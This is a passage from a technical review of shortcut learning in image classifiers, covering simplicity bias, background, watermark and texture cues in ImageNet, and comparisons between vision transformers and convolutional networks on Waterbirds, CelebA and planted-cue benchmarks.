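Lim and colleagues question how much an output penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut. In their analysis, as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those of a network trained on squared error, which still gives more weight to the majority's cue. If training already uses squared error, the penalty doesn't change the relative weights at all. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on squared error and found a shortcut bias. Gradient starvation under cross-entropy can therefore increase reliance on a shortcut, but shortcut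 learning doesn't require it.

Randomness in training may also affect which feature a network relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits in which colour served as a shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, while smaller batches, which make each gradient step noisier, reduced it. Their theory treats each example as a player in a game whose strategy is to push the network towards either the shortcut or the core feature, such as the digit. It predicts that gradient descent favours the shortcut when each step uses the whole training set and the core feature when each step uses a small batch.

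The proof assumes that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two features, which is a strong assumption for networks that share most of their weights. The claim that noisier steps help also fits poorly with *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, which found greater reliance on shortcuts at higher learning rates, even though higher rates make the steps noisier.

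### Predicting the cue from the cue itself

A useful theory of availability should predict which cue a network will use before anyone trains it. Researchers have tried several measures.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured the decodability of features in untrained networks with random weights. Decodability is how accurately a simple linear classifier can read a feature from a network's internal activations. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In two convolutional architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape, then texture.

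They then trained both architectures on images in which two features predicted the label perfectly. When colour was paired with shape, the trained networks represented colour much better. When shape was paired with texture, they represented shape better. The order was the same as in the untrained networks, for both architectures. The feature represented less well sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label.

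Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would use an easy feature over a more reliable one. They trained a fully connected network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required a nonlinear combination of inputs. The hard feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. The network used it when the easy feature's predictivity was low, but already used the easy feature instead when that feature's predictivity was 0.8. Here too, the easier feature was more decodable before training.

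Of the measures in this section, initial decodability has the clearest record of predicting, before training, which cues networks will prefer, but only for a few cues drawn in a particular way. Its ranking does not hold across datasets, so one has to measure decodability again for each new set of images. Networks preferred shape to texture in these images, whereas those in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* followed texture instead of shape. The two studies used different textures and shapes, and in the second, texture did not compete with an equally predictive cue in the same way.

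Another measure is a feature's simplicity, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and four if the labels alternate over five bands.

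They built data with 50 coordinates, one of the simple kind and 49 with five bands each. Every coordinate predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made essentially no difference.

The result held across several architectures and optimizers. It also held for images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, where the networks used only the digit. Networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone when noise limited its accuracy to at most 95% and the other coordinates predicted the label perfectly. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such studies used partly synthetic data because the field had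 no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition for networks with one hidden layer and establish that these networks have the bias.

In these datasets, the number of pieces always predicted which feature the networks would use. This rule is hard to apply to other data, since nobody knows how many pieces a boundary between water and forest needs. The networks probably also ignored the other features completely because the data was so tidy. The networks that Ghosal and colleagues tested on Waterbirds usually kept their answer when the background changed, so they used the bird as well.

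Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity in a way that works on images. They trained ResNets of different widths to recognize a single cue and recorded how many weights the smallest successful network needed:

| Cue in the drawn shapes | Weights needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Their ResNet also preferred the cues in this order in the comparison described earlier, and it preferred size when the researchers removed colour from the valid cues. To explain this, they draw on earlier theory that random settings of a network's weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. Training is then more likely to end at a solution that uses a simple cue.

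They checked this by starting the network at a solution that used one cue, disturbing the weights, and training again. Solutions based on colour stayed in place after large disturbances, while solutions based on other cues drifted towards colour. But shape was more stable than size in this test, the reverse of the order in the table. The weight counts also come from one family of convolutional networks, so they don't show directly that size is simpler than shape for a transformer. On the photographs of faces, none of the three labelled cues fully explained the networks' accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used an unlabelled cue, which can't be ranked by complexity until someone identifies it.

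### What the network sees first

If networks learn available features first, and those features then reduce the gradient for the others, the order of the training data should affect which features networks use. The early-cue study tested this with its shapes and textures. After ordinary training, when shape and texture conflicted, its convolutional network classified 88% of images by texture and its transformer 94%.

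When the convolutional network began with random textures and the transformer with images that emphasized structure, these figures fell to 10% and 13%. Texture had to stop being predictive at the start of training, and degrading the early images while leaving texture as predictive as before was less effective.

The benefit didn't last when the cue became reliable again. In another experiment, the researchers laid artificial textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object and trained two convolutional networks from scratch. Accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with the object averaged 31% when textures had matched the label 10% of the time in training, which is chance, and 9% when they had matched 75% of the time. The networks then trained further on images in which the texture was a strong clue. After one pass, accuracy in the 10% group fell to 5%. After 48 passes, it was 0%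 in every group, and every network classified all the conflicting images by texture.

Early training can delay a shortcut, but a highly available and predictive cue took over when it returned, which is evidence that what a network learns first does not always stay dominant. The experiments used planted textures and mostly small networks, so they may overstate how fast a subtler cue would take over. Still, they suggest that the data in the last stage of training can matter more than the data in the first.

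### What remains specific to an architecture

The kernel analyses cover fully connected networks, not convolution or attention, though tests with ResNets show that their predictions carry over to some convolutional networks. The case for a cause that all architectures share therefore rests on two results. In theory, nonlinear units are enough to produce a shortcut bias, and all the common designs contain them. In the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, three very different designs also relied most on the same cue.

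Hermann and Lampinen compared networks' internal representations by checking whether two networks treated the same pairs of images as similar. The training task affected the result much more than the architecture or the layer they examined. Two networks trained to recognize shape had a similarity of 0.62, while two trained to recognize texture, the harder feature, had a similarity of 0.41. Two networks that both take an easy shortcut may therefore resemble each other more than two that have both learned a difficult core feature, although similar representations don't guarantee the same errors.

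Architecture still affects how strongly a network relies on the feature it favors. Depth increased this reliance in fully connected networks, so comparing a shallow network of one type with a deep network of another mixes the effects of depth and network type.

The early-cue study trained a small convolutional network and a small attention-based network on handwritten digits filled with textures that matched the digit to varying degrees. Both networks then had one pass of training on data with a strong texture cue. When textures had matched the digit 25% of the time in the first stage, accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with the digit was 63% for the convolutional network and 95% for the attention network. When textures had always matched, it was 3% and 48%. Both networks did worse when the early cue was more reliable, but the attention network was much more accurate in both cases.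 The result comes from a single pair of tiny networks.

How available a cue is also depends partly on the network. Position is much more available to a fully connected network than to a convolutional one. Hermann and Lampinen found that availability differed even between two convolutional networks. In images of large letters made up of small ones, a linear classifier could identify both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, but with only about 25% accuracy from a late layer of an untrained ResNet-50. Two architectures are most likely to take the same shortcut when one cue is far more available to both than any other cue, as colour was in the drawn shapes. When the cues are closer in availability, differences between the networks may determine which cue each one uses.

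## Backgrounds, watermarks and textures in image datasets

Researchers choose the cues in artificial datasets, but in large collections of photographs from the web, the cues arise unplanned from the habits of the people who took and posted the images. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) cites the example of Pascal VOC, an older collection in which about one fifth of the horse pictures contain a tag from their source, which models learned to use to recognize horses. The best-studied cues of this kind are the backgrounds, watermarks and textures in ImageNet.

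### Backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) that classifiers often fail on animals photographed in unfamiliar places, but an unfamiliar place can also change the light, the distance and the camera angle. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. An algorithm cut the objects out of the test photographs, and the researchers pasted them onto other scenes. In one version of the test, the new scene came from another picture of the same class, and in the other it came from a random class. The drop in accuracy between them is the background gap:

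background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

Comparing with the original photographs would exaggerate the effect, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that can cause a network to make errors. Both pasted versions have these edges, so subtracting one result from the other largely cancels their influence.

The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine broad classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The networks were all convolutional, among them ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images could explain the smaller gap for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Dividing the nine classes into 144 reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training images barely changed it. They left the difference unexplained.

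Changing the training data had a much larger effect. Training a ResNet-50 on objects pasted onto random backgrounds almost eliminated the background gap, and its accuracy on random backgrounds was 17.3 points higher than after ordinary training. It did somewhat worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue. Since the architecture was the same, the gap must depend heavily on the data.

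Xiao and colleagues also found that networks trained on images without the objects classified around 40% to 50% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. Part of this accuracy may come from the blanked-out box left in place of each object, since the size of the box is a clue to the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, apparently by using that clue. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This figure comes from a search for the worst background, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

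More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background did not match the object. Their use of the object had improved faster than their use of the background. These results do not establish whether later architectures still depend on backgrounds.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the test on 35 pretrained models, including convolutional networks, many vision transformers and one version of CLIP. They also varied how badly the background fitted the object. To measure the fit, they used the last layer of a classifier, which holds one list of weights for each class. Classes that a network treats as similar have lists that point in similar directions, so the distance between classes i and j is

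Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two lists. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten networks. They then removed the objects from photographs, filled the holes, and pasted other objects into the scenes, which gave them 953,862 images.

All 35 models became less accurate as the distance between the object and the scene's original class grew. From the closest pairs to the most distant, accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points, with a range of 9 to 19 across models. The average fall was 9.9 points after adjusting for the size and position of the objects and for differences in difficulty among scenes and cutouts.

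The distance measure used weights from eight of the 35 models, which could have made the result circular. But models from unrelated families still lost 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the eight. When distance was instead based on a hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again. The decline therefore holds when distance reflects how alike classes look to a classifier, but not for every measure of how well a background fits.

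A common decline does not show that the models fail on the same images, or that the background determines their wrong answers. The scenes without objects provide better evidence about the background's role. When a model misclassified one of these scenes, its answer was among the 25 classes closest to the missing object about 25% of the time, compared with 2.9% by chance. The rate was 7 to 11 times chance for every model. Backgrounds thus bias different architectures towards similar groups of labels, though to different degrees.

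The effect of the background also varies between scenes. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds in the main experiment, accuracy tended to rise rather than fall as the object became less related to the scene. These backgrounds were more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings, while most of the loss in accuracy came from natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest the pattern may arise because people expect a wider range of objects indoors or in a street, but they did not test this explanation.

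One vision transformer was examined more closely by checking which class each image patch pointed to. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the correct object, and the correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. In most of the additional errors at large distances, however, few patches pointed to the object. The network had often failed to detect it, and a better way of combining the patches would not fix this.

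### Watermarks

The "carton" class in ImageNet contains a much less obvious cue, a watermark. Many of its training photographs have Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) suspect that the watermarks came from the web, where manufacturers mark their product pictures. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which is used for testing, has the watermark. A ResNet-50 classified 48% of these pictures correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

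An earlier analysis had traced the cue in VGG16, an older convolutional network. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that carton images often also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner. Networks are unlikely to use these, because standard preprocessing crops out the corners. Whether a network can learn a cue from a training set can therefore depend on how the images are cropped.

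Li and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-W, by laying transparent Chinese text over the middle of every validation image. They measured how much the text changed accuracy over all 1,000 classes and on cartons alone, where accuracy should rise if a network takes the text as a sign of a carton. The table gives some of their results, in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Change over all classes | Change on cartons |
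|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| RegNet (convolutional) | ImageNet | −14.1 | +32 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (transformer) | web images with text | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (transformer) | two billion web images with text | −3.6 | +16 |

In every model tested, overall accuracy fell and accuracy on cartons rose. The overall drop varied widely, but the gain on cartons was similar for the four models trained on ImageNet alone and smaller for CLIP, whose training images also include watermarked cartons. The validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a gain of 12 points means six more cartons recognized and a gain of 16 means eight, and small differences in this column mean little.

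The overall drop is a poorer measure of the shortcut. For the ResNet-50, the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7, so answering "carton" probably explains only part of the loss. Text across the middle of a picture also hides some of the object. Li and colleagues tried other texts on the ResNet-50, with results they report in the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023):

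| Text laid over the images | Change over all classes | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" in Chinese, three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean, twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| "One" to "six" in Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | −6.4 | +8 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

The English and Arabic texts reduced overall accuracy about as much as the Chinese numbers did, but had little effect on cartons. The network seems to respond to dense, squarish characters like those in the training images, whatever they mean. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its content, though the Chinese text they chose for ImageNet-W produced by far the largest drop in accuracy. With a different text, the average effect on the models might have been much smaller.

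Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, most of them convolutional, plus the transformers ViT and BEiT. They made four copies of each of 998 images, adding random Chinese characters to one copy, Latin letters to another, Hindi characters to the third and digits to the fourth. For every class, they then measured how well the network's score for that class separated marked from unmarked images. The classes that responded most to Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits were ones that normally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The classes that responded most to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which don't normally involve text, and the separation was much better. In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese characters.

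This test measures a shift in a class's score, which may be too small to change the network's answer, so the network does not necessarily give wrong answers for all 285 sensitive classes. But the test shows that one kind of watermark can affect many classes besides the one where people first noticed the effect. Bykov and colleagues also found an easy partial remedy. When they reused a DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, for a different image collection, leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of its internal features greatly reduced the new classifier's response to Chinese characters. Leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy.

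*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the watermark test to newer models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Its watermarks are English class names, such as "church". Because the benchmark also adds the matching names to training images, it can show how strongly these models respond to an added cue, but not whether they had already learned one from the web.

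### Textures and frequencies

Unlike a watermark, texture belongs to the object. A cat has fur in almost every photograph, so a network can recognize cats by their fur without learning their outline. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that making them rely more on shape improves accuracy and robustness. A ResNet-50 mostly followed texture on the cue-conflict images described earlier, which test the same idea.

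Another test repaints photographs in the styles of other pictures, which changes their textures but leaves their outlines largely intact. The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues used as a baseline scored 76.4% on ordinary ImageNet images and 7.0% on the repainted ones. Repainting also alters colour and fine detail, so not all of this loss is due to texture.

Whether networks favour texture over shape depends on the images, as Hermann and Lampinen's drawn shapes showed, and ImageNet offers many distinctive textures.

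Wang and colleagues approached the question through frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with broad waves that give the layout of light and dark and fine waves that give edges and grain. A class has a frequency shortcut if a network can recognize it from a small set of these waves, which mostly correspond to textures. To find such sets, the researchers used a search that narrows in stages:

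1. They divide the range of frequencies into patches and draw many random selections, each keeping 60% of the patches.
2. They filter training images so that only the selected frequencies remain, and measure the network's loss on each class.
3. For each class, they keep the selections with the lowest loss and search within them again, using smaller patches.

After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Wang and colleagues count a class as subject to a shortcut if a network still recognizes more than a chosen share of the class's test images from these frequencies alone.

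The method was applied to two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), a vision transformer (ViT-B) and CCT, a transformer that includes convolutional layers. All four used shortcuts for some classes. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognized 66% of window screen images when they were complete and 94% when they were reduced to the selected frequencies. ResNet-50 and ViT-B behaved similarly on this class.

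The last figure may overstate the shortcut. It measures how many window screens the network labels correctly after filtering, but not how many other objects it would also label "window screen". If the filter leaves a grid-like pattern in every picture, a network could score well by labeling them all "window screen". A high score also shows only that the frequencies are enough for recognition, not that the network relies on them when it sees the whole picture.

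The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when tested on newly collected photographs and on images corrupted with noise, blur or simulated bad weather, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. CCT had the most classes with shortcuts. It was almost as accurate as the ResNet-50 on ordinary images, and it scored higher on the corrupted images, at 57.7% against 48.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT uses frequency shortcuts without neglecting other features. A shifted test set that preserves texture can therefore make a texture-dependent network look robust, whatever its architecture.

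### When a dataset offers several shortcuts

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but ImageNet has background, watermark and texture shortcuts together. Li and colleagues found that a method for reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. To study this in a controlled setting, they built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background beside a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both mismatch the car in only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%).

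The next table gives ResNet-50 results averaged over six runs. The last three columns show how many points accuracy falls when only the background, only the object, or both don't match the car.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT, one initial pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −37.6 |
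| JTT, two initial passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With standard training, accuracy drops to 28.4% when both cues are wrong. This is well below chance, so the network is following the cues. The drop is also far larger than the sum of the drops when each cue alone is wrong. One correct cue can outweigh a wrong one, so a test that changes only one cue will understate how much the network relies on both.

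The JTT method trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as likely conflicting examples, and repeats them 100 times in a second round of training. When the first round was one pass through the data, JTT made the network rely less on the background and slightly more on the object. When the first round was two passes, the effect reversed. Presumably the network picked up a different cue in the first round in each case, so its mistakes revealed only that cue.

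The evidence for a trade-off is weaker on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, a standard remedy for reliance on texture, gained 52 points of accuracy on cartons when the watermark was added, compared with 40 after ordinary training. But the watermark reduced its overall accuracy by less (17.3 points instead of 26.7), and its accuracy on ordinary images was only 60.1%. Li and colleagues also extended a method that uses one deliberately biased network to find a shortcut, using two such networks to find two. This increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 32 points, a difference of one picture.

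In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on versions of ImageNet-9 with natural backgrounds, added watermarks, or both. Performance on shifted test sets was worst after training with backgrounds, best with watermarks, and in between with both. They conclude that backgrounds are the stronger shortcut, and that removing a weaker shortcut could make a model more dependent on a stronger one. This ranking applies to their watermarks, which varied in font, size and position and were therefore harder to learn than a fixed mark.

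Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced reliance on both cues in UrbanCars. It trains a separate final layer for each cue, using images in which that cue has been altered, and a small classifier that predicts which kind of change an image shows. The developer must know in advance which cues to alter, so the method could not have protected a network against the carton watermark before someone noticed it.

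## Do vision transformers rely on shortcuts less than convolutional networks?

In the watermark tests on ImageNet, vision transformers lost less overall accuracy than convolutional networks, but the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by about as much in both. Self-attention could help a network find a bird anywhere in a photograph, but it could equally help the network use a misleading cue from anywhere in the image. Transformers also lack the assumptions built into convolution, so they have to learn more from their data, and Ghosal and colleagues note that one might therefore expect them to learn spurious correlations more readily. In their experiments, whether transformers relied on these correlations less than convolutional networks depended on the size of the pretraining dataset.

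### Results on Waterbirds

They compared ViT, the standard vision transformer, with BiT (Big Transfer), a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet. They tested three sizes of each, with versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k and on the larger ImageNet-21k. The ImageNet-1k transformers were DeiT models, which have the same architecture as ViT but are pretrained differently. They fine-tuned every network on Waterbirds with standard training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

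| Network | Parameters (millions) | After ImageNet-1k | After ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base (DeiT-B, ViT-B) | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Transformer, small (DeiT-S, ViT-S) | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, tiny (DeiT-Ti, ViT-Ti) | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| BiT R50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |

After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B scored almost nine points higher than the best BiT model, which has more than twice as many parameters. When the models were pretrained on ImageNet-1k instead, every transformer scored below every BiT model. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks when the pretraining dataset is large enough, but less robust when it is small.

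Other tests after ImageNet-21k pretraining also favoured the transformers, by varying margins. When the background changed, ViT-B kept its answer in 93.9% of the image pairs, against 92.9% for the best BiT. ViT-B led by one point on this measure but by nine points in the worst group, which suggests that part of its advantage came from recognizing difficult birds better rather than from ignoring the background.

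A much larger difference appeared when Ghosal and colleagues tested the networks on scenes without birds. A network that relies on water to identify waterbirds should respond to an empty lake much as it does to a picture of a waterbird. The researchers scored each image by how familiar it was to the network. A bird picture scored higher than an empty scene 91.0% of the time for ViT-B and 59.0% for the largest BiT, where 50% would mean the score could not separate the two. In a similar test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the results were much closer, at 88.4% and 85.3%.

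On CelebA, models had to recognize grey hair, and gender was the spurious cue because about 80% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-B reached 94.1% accuracy in the worst group, and the best BiT reached 89.8%. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the order reversed again, though by much less than on Waterbirds, with BiT R50x1 at 90.9% and the best transformer at 88.0%. BiT R50x1 did worse with the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, reaching 87.7%.

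### Two proposed explanations

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to their ability to learn from the few training examples that conflict with the shortcut. To test this, they removed waterbirds on land from the training set before fine-tuning ViT-S and BiT R50x1. Both networks got worse with fewer of these images, but BiT declined faster and was close to chance once 90% were gone, leaving about five.

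They also credit global attention, which lets each patch draw on the whole image at once. For one fine-tuned ViT-B, they multiplied the attention weights of successive layers to estimate which patches each patch drew on most. These were mostly on parts of the bird, such as its beak, claws and plumage, even for a waterbird on land. This shows where information flows in a few example pictures, but not that the information decided the answer.

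In a second test, they restricted the network at test time so that each patch could attend only to patches within a set distance. Worst-group accuracy fell as the limit tightened, and at a distance of two the network misclassified every image in the smallest group. But they had fine-tuned the network without any limit. Blocking connections that it learned to use would probably damage it regardless of what those connections do, and a damaged network may default to the more common label. A fairer test would compare networks trained with local attention from the start.

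The fine-tuning recipes also differed. The transformers had a learning rate ten times as high as BiT's and trained for two to four times as many steps. Training length matters because a ViT-S's accuracy on conflicting examples levelled off after about 50 passes through the data, compared with about 30 for its average accuracy. BiT's 500 steps amount to about 53 passes, so it may have had enough training. It is unknown whether its learning rate suited it as well as the transformers' rate suited them.

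### A comparison with equal tuning

Zhang and colleagues set out to make the comparison fair. They direct their criticism at a journal version of the study, published by Ghosal and Li in 2024. For each of eight architectures of similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, they searched the same grid of four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Their results on Waterbirds were:

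| Network | Family | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 34.4% |
| BiT-S | convolutional | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 47.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2-T | convolutional | 51.9% |
| Hiera-T | transformer | 43.6% |
| ViT-S | transformer | 43.7% |
| DeiT III-S | transformer | 51.5% |
| Swin-T | transformer | 52.1% |

The best network in each family scored about 52%, and the 0.2-point difference is well within the reported uncertainty of about 1.3 points for each. The differences within a family are much larger. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design modernized after transformers appeared, did far better than the older ResNet-50. Transformers would therefore look much more robust in a comparison of only ResNet-50 and Swin, but much less robust in a comparison of only ViT-S and ConvNeXt V2. On CelebA, Zhang and colleagues tested two networks from each family, and all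 four scored between 42.7% and 44.8%.

The Swin result also shows that a transformer doesn't need global attention to do relatively well, at least after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Swin computes attention within small windows of the image that shift from layer to layer, so its patches cannot all attend to one another at once. It still scored 8 points higher than ViT-S and about the same as DeiT III-S, both of which use global attention. However, these networks were also pretrained with different recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

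### Weaknesses of the reply

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied privacy, specifically how easily an outsider can tell that a particular image was in a network's training set. Their method requires many copies of each network, each trained on a random half of the data, so each copy learned from about 2,400 images, with 28 waterbirds on land instead of 56. They trained all eight architectures the same way and stopped before the networks fitted every training image, because networks that have memorized their data are easier to attack. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified only about half of its worst training group correctly. By contrast, Ghosal and colleagues pretrained their transformer and BiT networks on ImageNet-21k, and all but the smallest fitted their training sets perfectly.

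Both choices should lower worst-group accuracy, and they probably explain part of the most puzzling difference between the studies. BiT with 23.5 million parameters scored 63.5% in the first study and 42.4% in the second. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this 21-point difference, which is larger than any difference between the two families in either study. The experiment that removed waterbirds on land may help explain it, since BiT's performance fell more than ViT's when these images became scarce. However, that experiment used networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so its result may not apply here.

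Zhang and colleagues argue that Ghosal and colleagues tuned their networks badly, citing their own small DeiT, which scored 4.7 points higher despite having less data. But Zhang and colleagues used DeiT III, a 2022 version with the same architecture and a new training recipe, while Ghosal and colleagues used the original DeiT, so the improvement may come from the recipe. Zhang and colleagues also object that DeiT's pretraining used heavy data augmentation and other refinements that BiT's did not. That cannot explain why DeiT did worse than BiT in the first study, because such refinements, if they help as the gap between ViT-S and DeiT III-S suggests, gave DeiT an advantage.

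The two studies also disagree less than the reply implies. All eight networks in the reply were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and the first study had already found no advantage for transformers with that pretraining. Zhang and colleagues show that a well-chosen transformer can match a well-chosen convolutional network in that setting. They did not test the claim that transformers do better after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, so the evidence for that claim still comes from a comparison with unequal training recipes.

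### Planted cues

Experiments that plant an artificial cue and train networks from scratch remove the influence of pretraining. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed a single pixel in each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to protect the images from unauthorized use by making them useless for training. Every image in a class received the same colour at the same position. For each class, a search tried all 1,024 positions with each of eight extreme colours and picked the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pixels. With ten classes and only eight colours, at least two classes shared a colour, so a network needed the pixel's position as well as its colour to tell every class apart by the pixel.

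They then tested the networks on ordinary images, where guessing gives 10%:

| Network | Family | Trained on ordinary images | Trained with the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | convolutional, old and small | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| CVT-7-4 | transformer | 87.5% | 18.2% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | transformer with some convolution | 89.0% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | convolutional | 96.1% | 12.8% |
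| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 94.1% | 11.5% |

Every network learned the pixel and little else. To confirm this, Wu and colleagues moved the pixels onto other images, so that the pixel belonged to one class and the picture usually to another. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered data predicted the pixel's class 72% of the time, compared with 10%, or chance, for one trained on ordinary images. The transformers kept slightly more accuracy than the modern convolutional networks, but all of them had very low accuracy. Size made no consistent difference. WideResNets with between 0.37 million and 146 million parameters scored between 15% and 22%.

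Changing the training procedure made far more difference than changing the architecture. Accuracy varied by 11 points across the six architectures. The ResNet-18 reached 62% with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image and so sometimes hides the pixel, and 80% when Wu and colleagues added RandAugment, which applies random distortions. The best remedy depends on the cue, however. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it fail, left accuracy at 11% with the pixel cue. With another planted cue, a faint noise pattern spread over the whole image, it raised accuracy from 20% to 83%, about what adversarial training reaches on unaltered images.

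That noise pattern is also an example of a cue that suits one architecture more than others. An earlier method had generated it using a ResNet-18, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 20% for ResNet-18 and to between 24% and 28% for the other five networks. The one-pixel cue, which the search chose without using any network, lowered accuracy by 4 points more than the noise pattern did for ResNet-18 and by 5 to 12 points more for the others.

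In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, transformers relied on planted cues more than convolutional networks did. The one-pixel experiment showed a small difference in the opposite direction. The cue in the first paper was a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels whose position alone indicated the class. This may explain why transformers relied on it more, because position is harder for a convolutional network to use than for a transformer or a fully connected network. The pixels in *One-Pixel Shortcut* mostly differed in colour too, which small filters detect easily.

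The 2025 study's measure of reliance may also have disadvantaged the transformers. It subtracted each network's accuracy on images without the patch from its accuracy on images with it. Accuracy with the patch was nearly perfect for all three designs, so the difference mostly reflects how well each one classified unmarked images. Transformers trained from scratch on small datasets tend to be less accurate even without a shortcut, which may partly explain their larger drop. In the one-pixel table, for example, they reach 87% to 89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94% to 96% for the modern convolutional networks. The study also reconstructed typical training images from each trained network. The transformers' reconstructions were the most distorted and the most dominated by traces of the patch, which supports the ranking, though only by visual inspection.

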